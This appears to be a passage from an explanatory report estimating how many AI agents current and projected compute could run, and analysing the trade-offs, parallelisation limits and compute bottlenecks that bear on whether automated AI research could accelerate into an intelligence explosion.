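Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started instead from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They calculated how many GB300-class chips could be supplied with the HBM that manufacturers were expected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents at once, using the most capable models. Because agents can run all week, they could work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek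 V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

These numbers are hard to compare with today's stock of chips because much of that memory has yet to ship. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth at about 3.3-fold a year. At five agents per chip, 15 million chips could run 75 million agents. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they had a quarter of the 15 million chips and used 44% of their share to run models, as Denain and colleagues estimated for OpenAI, they could run about 8 million agents.

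The only known figure for agents in operation is far lower. In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at a time on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering. At five agents per chip, they would need 6,000 H100-class chips. Even with contexts of a million tokens, they would need about 60,000 chips, a small share of what a leading developer owns. The figure leaves out Anthropic's other internal systems and all the agents that customers run, so it doesn't measure the company's capacity. It may reflect how many agents staff could usefully direct, or how much compute was left after training and serving customers.

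### Number, size, speed and training

For a fixed stock of chips at fixed utilisation, the formula makes the number of agents, the model's active parameters and the speed of each agent trade off directly. The million chips in the example could do any of these:

| Choice | Agents | Active parameters | Tokens per second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 million | 200 billion | 50 |
| Smaller model | 50 million | 20 billion | 50 |
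| Larger model | 500,000 | 2 trillion | 50 |
| Faster agents | 500,000 | 200 billion | 500 |
| Half the chips used for training | 2.5 million | 200 billion | 50 |

Because of memory limits, running agents faster takes more chips than the table suggests, so forecasts of very fast agents often assume specialized chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which a leading company at the end of 2027 uses only 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, mostly on specialized chips. The scenario also depends on large improvements in algorithms.

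The same number of agents will finish fewer tasks if each task takes more reasoning. Five million agents writing 50 tokens a second produce about 22 trillion tokens a day. If a task takes 100,000 tokens, they finish 216 million tasks a day. If it takes a million, they finish a tenth as many, though perhaps with better results. A company therefore has to decide whether to give a hard problem to one agent that thinks for a week or to many that think for an hour.

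Training competes with all of these uses for chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the common assumption that a developer will train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on the same chips. If the copies occupy the cluster, the developer has nowhere to train the next model. Serving customers also takes chips, and Sevilla estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

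Cheaper models ease the trade-off. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If the savings came entirely from using less hardware time, chips that run a million agents of a certain ability this year could run 13 million next year. But some of the fall must come from cheaper chips and lower profit margins, and developers tend to spend the savings on more capable models.

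The number of agents may also depend on what customers will pay. Li and Bye calculate that if companies used 20% of the projected compute for paid work at current prices, they would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold annually, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that or prices fall, many of the agents the chips could run will have no paid work.

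### Do more agents add up to more intelligence?

A company can answer twice as many customer questions with twice as many agents, because each conversation is separate. But in research, a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and combine the results.

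Some steps have to wait for others. If a share q of a job must happen in sequence and n agents can divide the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (q + (1 − q)/n)

The part of a job that must be done in sequence limits how much extra agents can speed it up, a rule known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. When a tenth of the job is sequential, 10 agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one agent, 100 agents finish it 9.2 times as fast, and a million finish it just under 10 times as fast. Agents that think faster could shorten the sequential part if it consists of thinking, but not if it consists of month-long training runs whose results determine the next experiment. A project that needs 12 such runs in a row will take at least a year, however many agents work on it.

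Copies of one model also share its mistakes. A hundred and one independent advisers who are each right 60% of the time would give a correct majority verdict about 98% of the time. If they are identical copies that always make the same mistake, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Between these extremes, averaging n estimates whose errors have a correlation of c is as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

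n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With a correlation of 0.1 between agents, a million agents are worth about 10 independent ones. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could reduce the correlation by training agents differently or giving them different information. Trammell thinks AI teams are much less varied than human ones for now, but he expects that they could eventually be more varied.

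Shared mistakes matter less when something other than the agents can check the answer, as Lean does for proofs, or when each agent can search a different part of the data. But in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents with money left over failed to rethink a weak research plan, and adding a thousand more with the same weakness might only have produced similar plans.

Agents also have advantages over human teams. New copies start with everything the model knows, can receive the full record of a project at once, and don't need years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. After that, he argues, the limit would rise only as fast as methods of dividing and coordinating research improve, and improving them is itself a research problem.

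### Could a shortage of compute stop AI research from speeding itself up?

Denain and colleagues estimate that leading AI developers have about 10,000 employees in total, not all of them researchers. If even one in ten of OpenAI's hypothetical 7 million digital workers could do research, they would outnumber those employees 70 to one. They might then set off the software intelligence explosion that Forethought imagines. Critics reply that these digital researchers would soon be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

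Much of this dispute is about how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, researchers who lack compute can make up for it with more thought. When it is below 1, the scarce input eventually holds everything back. A standard formula is:

progress = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is research labour and K is compute, both set to 1 at the start. The equal weights are an assumption. Here is what happens to the rate of progress if labour increases while compute stays fixed:

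| σ | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 266 times | No limit |

So the value of σ matters a great deal, and the data don't settle it. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) from the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute were good substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, which makes full-scale experiments need more compute, the two became complements (σ below 1). Four companies over ten years provide little data. None of them increased its research staff a thousandfold without buying more chips, so any estimate has to extrapolate far beyond what has happened.

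The result depends on whether researchers need experiments on models as large as the best ones. If small experiments are enough, better software reduces the compute each one needs, so the same chips can run more of them as research advances. Smarter agents could also choose experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. These improvements help much less if an idea has to work at full scale before anyone can trust it.

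Forethought doubts that a lack of data would stop AI research from accelerating, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. But it takes seriously the possibility that a lack of compute would. Past progress needed exponential increases in compute, and some improvements may work only in models trained with more compute than earlier ones. If algorithms would improve half as fast with training compute held constant, Forethought would halve its estimate of r, the number that determines whether research accelerates. It says this could "very plausibly" prevent a software intelligence explosion.

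In such models, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If better software increases research effort in proportion, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling in 12 months, the next two take about 9.5 and 7.6 months, so progress accelerates. With r at 0.75, they take about 15 and 19 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. These values are illustrative, but they show how a modest correction to r for compute could reverse a forecast.

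Trammell adds that r isn't enough either, because standard models assume that more researchers always speed up progress, however many there already are. In his model, the explosion can still happen if methods of working in parallel improve quickly enough. Otherwise, automating research speeds up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. He thinks some kind of explosion is still likely, but that nobody can forecast its timing well without knowing how fast those methods improve. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much more they achieve in a fixed time.
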